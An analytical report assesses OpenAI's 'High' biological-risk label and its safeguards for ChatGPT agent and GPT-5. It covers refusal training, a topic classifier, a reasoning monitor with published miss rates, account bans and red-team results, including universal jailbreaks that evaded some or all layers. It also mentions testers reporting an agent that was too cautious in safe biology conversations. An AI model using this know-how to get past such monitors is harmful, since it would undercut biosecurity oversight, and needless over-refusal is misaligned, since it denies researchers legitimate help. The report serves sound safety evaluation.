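The match is imperfect, though far better than OpenAI's one-hour quiz. The internet of 2025 has four more years of papers and videos than that of 2021, which would make AI's contribution look smaller. Participants also could not post questions on forums or email anyone for help, which would make AI's contribution look larger. Four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

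The trial may overstate the danger because it supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. It may also understate the danger, because participants received only four hours of training in using AI and the trial ended after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users would improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, and staff at several AI companies, including OpenAI, advised on it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and their funders had no authority over the design.

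The trial's timing limits what it can show about OpenAI's labels. Participants mostly used models of o3's generation, which OpenAI had judged below High, so a modest effect is consistent with that judgement. GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, which makes a much larger effect from GPT-5 unlikely but doesn't exclude one. The trial provides no evidence about the models of 2026, which score higher on TroubleshootingBench and tacit knowledge.

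Evidence for a larger effect comes from written work, chiefly the planning task in Anthropic's trial, on which people with Claude Opus 4 scored more than twice as high as those without it. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that both findings could be true, because AI may help a beginner a great deal with finding and organising information but much less at the bench, where the work depends on technique and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

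### Two meanings of "reached High"

If reaching High means that OpenAI applied the label, the forecast came true on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. The label matters because it decides which safeguards a model must have, and OpenAI had made the forecast partly to explain why it was preparing them. It has since treated its main models as High, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A company that waited for proof of the capability before applying the label would have to release a dangerous model first or run trials that take longer than the interval between its launches. The weakness of this reading is that OpenAI was judging its own forecast.

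Several kinds of evidence suggest that models have reached High, if High means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Models now outperform strong individual experts on most of OpenAI's question sets. Anthropic measured a large gain in planning, and the pooled laboratory estimate suggests that the effect is more likely positive than not. The 2021 baseline is also a low bar. OpenAI has never put a number on "meaningful", so a 1.4-fold improvement might qualify.

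By OpenAI's own account, this case was weak in the summer of 2025. It was stronger by June 2026, but when OpenAI stated that its evaluations met the threshold, it did not give a pass mark for the tests most relevant to novices or report a trial in which novices used the model. If the statement is correct, a model crossed the threshold sometime in the 15 months after the forecast, but no published result shows more precisely when.

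## What OpenAI promised for High models, what it did and how outsiders judged it

OpenAI must protect any model it labels High. In the 18 June 2025 post that repeated its forecast, the company wrote that it would not release a model that reached High until it was "confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated". In biology, this meant safeguards that would bar users from gaining expert capabilities. OpenAI also listed work that it had begun or planned, including monitoring its products and holding a biodefence summit.

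Heidecke, the head of safety systems, set a stricter standard when he discussed the post with Axios. He said OpenAI needed "near perfection" in detecting and preventing harmful use, and that neither 99% accuracy nor one failure in 100,000 would be enough. He added that staff would have to catch whatever the automated systems missed before it caused harm.

| Promise of June 2025 | What OpenAI has documented | Status |
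|---|---|---|
| No High model released until risks are sufficiently mitigated | The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Done, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Automated checks on all traffic for the models treated as High, with account bans | Done |
| Expert red-teaming | Several campaigns before each launch, with published counts | Done |
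| Security for model weights | A general description of the controls | Effectiveness not shown |
| Access for vetted institutions | Programmes in preparation in 2025, a restricted biology model by June 2026 | Partly done |
| Laboratory studies with novices | No results in either system card | Not shown |
| Biodefence summit | Held in July 2025 | Done |

### How the safeguards work

OpenAI designed the safeguards for ChatGPT agent around a threat model, an account of who might misuse the product and how. It worked with SecureBio and other specialists to trace the stages by which someone might produce a known respiratory virus and identify those where AI would help most. OpenAI planned for novices, as the definition of High requires, and also chose to guard against experts seeking help with known threats.

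OpenAI then sorted biological content into three groups. Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with designing, altering or growing a self-replicating biological agent. A vaccine researcher may need this help as much as an attacker does. Low-risk content covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

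OpenAI trained the agent to refuse every weaponization request and to avoid detailed, practical answers on dual-use subjects. Because training sometimes fails, two automated systems also check the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast topic classifier sends anything related to biology to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that categorizes the content. The system blocks content that is too dangerous.

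OpenAI also looks for misuse across whole accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, search for people trying to make a weapon. OpenAI bans them and may notify the police in extreme cases. Finally, it runs a bug bounty, in which selected outside researchers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. A response team repairs the weaknesses that they or others find.

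The bans matter because OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model for weeks or months. If so, OpenAI may still stop the attacker after a safeguard fails several times. But a ban may come too late if a few good answers are enough.

### How the safeguards performed in tests

OpenAI published separate results for the trained models, the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor.

| Safeguard | Test material | Handled correctly | Missed |
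|---|---|---|---|
| Training of ChatGPT agent | Hard prompts from testers with biosafety-related doctorates | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| Training of gpt-5-thinking | The same set of prompts | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Topic classifier | Biology content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Reasoning monitor | Harmful content in a set of deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 16.2% |

The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful items in the test (its recall), and 64.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). The rest were false alarms, which OpenAI accepted in order to catch more dangerous content. It acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

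OpenAI built the test behind these figures from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and from borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, so the figures don't estimate how often the monitor fails in everyday use. The monitor should do better on blatant requests. But a serious attacker would look for hard cases, so the test is more relevant to the threat than a sample of ordinary conversations.

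If the classifier and the monitor failed independently at the published rates, about 20 of every 100 harmful items would escape both. The agent's training failed on about 12 of every 100 hard prompts, so if those failures were also independent, about 2 in 100 would get past all three layers. This estimate is rough because OpenAI tested each layer on different material. The true figure could be higher, because attackers look for requests that defeat every layer at once, or lower, because the system checks a conversation repeatedly. But 2 in 100 is far above the one in 100,000 that Heidecke called insufficient, so OpenAI depends heavily on catching users afterwards.

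OpenAI tested that part by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every tester active on those days was queued for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI can catch people who attack the product intensively, but weaker evidence that it can catch someone more patient.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the agent's classifier and monitor and reprinted their earlier test results without retesting them. Its framework allows this, and reuse is sensible when little has changed. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 differently, to give the most helpful answer it safely could instead of choosing between full help and refusal, so the monitor might do better or worse on GPT-5's answers than it did on the agent's.

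OpenAI also relied on old evidence when it said there was a low risk of GPT-5 users assembling dangerous knowledge from many individually harmless answers. It cited the novice quiz from the ChatGPT agent launch, but a one-hour quiz is a poor test of a risk that builds up over many sessions.

### What the red teams found

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced testers with biosafety-related doctorates. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 (about 9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Because testers sent in only the conversations they thought worth reviewing, including 69 they considered safe, this percentage is not the success rate of an attack. For each of the 16 submissions, OpenAI either fixed the problem before launch or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how often it did each.

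The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. Its staff could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning, which gave them a considerable advantage over an ordinary attacker. They began with o3 and older safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

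FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways to get past some, but not all, of its defences. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. It also thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

The GPT-5 campaigns were larger. On the Gray Swan platform, where people compete to break AI models, testers made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58. It concluded that its grading had wrongly counted the other two as harmful.

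In a separate exercise, 19 testers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours on GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked those too. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for another 80 hours and found one possible way past the whole safeguard system, but the answers it got that way were much worse.

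The most serious result came from the UK institute, which found several jailbreaks that defeated GPT-5's refusals but not OpenAI's monitor, and one that evaded every layer. On launch day, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", so it released GPT-5 before it had finished fixing a known way past all its defences. OpenAI responded that anyone developing the attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. That argument is reasonable if an attacker has to discover the method alone, but weaker if someone else shares it, which is why the speed of repair matters.

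These results show that OpenAI kept its promise of expert red-teaming and that the testing improved the product, but also that skilled people kept finding new weaknesses. So the system may be hard to defeat, but it is not nearly perfect.

### GPT-5 in other companies' products

GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI can see the developer's account but may not know which of the developer's customers is asking a question. OpenAI acknowledged that this makes it hard to tell a malicious developer from an innocent one with a malicious customer.

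To separate the two, OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each end user. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer use the identifier, and it may withdraw access if the developer refuses. The identifier lets OpenAI hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has cleared them, or reject all of that user's future requests. OpenAI may also ask developers for identity or payment details. It still screens answers for biological and chemical risks when it has agreed not to store a customer's data.

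Most of these controls are optional or depend on OpenAI noticing a problem first. A developer could start using GPT-5 without identifying end users. OpenAI's monitoring is the stronger protection because it runs on all traffic from gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, whoever built the product.

### Access for vetted researchers

Safeguards that keep detailed laboratory help from the public also keep it from scientists. The agent's testers reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology. OpenAI's remedy was to give vetted institutions access to what it called "maximally helpful models", for work such as developing diagnostics and treatments.

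OpenAI was still building the programme when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It planned to give approved users detailed answers to dual-use questions while continuing to block help with weapons. In both system cards, OpenAI judged the added risk "minimal" because of the programme's strict conditions and vetting. But it had published only broad criteria, such as an applicant's biosafety controls and intended use.

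OpenAI has since delivered a version of what it promised. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug research, in April 2026. In May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which helps trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed in June and was available only to approved organisations. These launches show that OpenAI restricts access, but not how carefully it checks applicants or how many legitimate researchers it turns away.

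### Weight security and laboratory studies

Anyone who stole a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, could run it without OpenAI's monitors or bans. The April 2025 framework therefore requires strict limits on access, staff on call around the clock for security incidents, and regular audits by outside firms. The framework also commits OpenAI to publishing summaries of its security findings.

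In the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI largely repeated its June description of its security controls, which listed access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, and monitoring. It gave no audit findings or results from simulated thefts, so readers can't tell whether these controls would stop a criminal group, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI has said it withholds details that could help people get around its safeguards. That justifies keeping specific weaknesses secret, but OpenAI could still publish an auditor's overall conclusion.

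Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the requirements themselves were too modest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, written before OpenAI had launched any High model, he argued that the company should already have most of these controls in place, because a model could be stolen before the company knew it was dangerous.

OpenAI committed less firmly to the laboratory studies, describing them as research it was investing in and not making a release depend on them. It had also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on the role of AI in practical biology. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was the kind of study OpenAI had described, but OpenAI did not run it.

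### The dispute over testing fine-tuned models

In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned, or given extra training, for particular kinds of misuse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring these tests in the new version. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported, but he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

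The framework still gives fine-tuning as an example of a suitable test when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. This distinction makes sense because anyone can retrain a model they have downloaded. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

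OpenAI reported using custom training to create helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Removing refusals shows more of what a model already knows, but it doesn't train the model to be better at a dangerous task. Adler's objection therefore applies to the models OpenAI treated as High, even though OpenAI did the stronger test, which includes that training, on a model it rated below High.

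### Who decides that the safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI makes this decision itself. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The group's advice draws on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI has published summaries of the reports for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 but keeps the full versions private because they contain information useful to attackers. The outside testers looked for weaknesses but did not decide whether to launch.

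The summaries leave out OpenAI's performance target for the reasoning monitor, which would help outsiders judge the decision without helping attackers. Under the framework, OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard must work. It published the target for the topic classifier, which had to catch at least 95% of biology content, and the classifier passed. Without a target for the monitor, readers can't tell whether its 83.8% on hard cases was a pass, a narrow failure or the best result available.

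OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch, but considered the risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who seek dangerous content may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expects to discover and fix publicly known attacks.

Mowshowitz had doubted this approach in advance. He thought the new biology thresholds made more sense than the old ones but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. He wrote that layers of defence would make misuse much harder, but that "no one knows how to make such defenses robust", so they would probably only reduce the danger and buy time. He also saw little in the framework to stop OpenAI's leadership from changing or ignoring the rules, although he credited the company with being open about that.

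The red-team results support Mowshowitz's view that the defences are not robust, since testers got past each generation of them. The results don't show whether delaying an attacker is enough. Delay is valuable if, as OpenAI describes the threat, an attacker needs weeks or months and risks detection throughout. Mowshowitz's pessimism is most persuasive for models well above the High threshold, which might give an attacker the necessary help much sooner. OpenAI described GPT-5 as still "on the cusp" of that threshold.

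The Nuclear Threat Initiative was more favourable. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and inviting outside testers. She also approved of the July summit, which brought together government researchers and non-governmental organisations. But she wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop a malicious user.

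OpenAI's framework suggests ways to answer that question, including measuring how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak and how fast human review is. OpenAI gave neither figure in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, although its case for releasing both models depends on acting faster than an attacker can.
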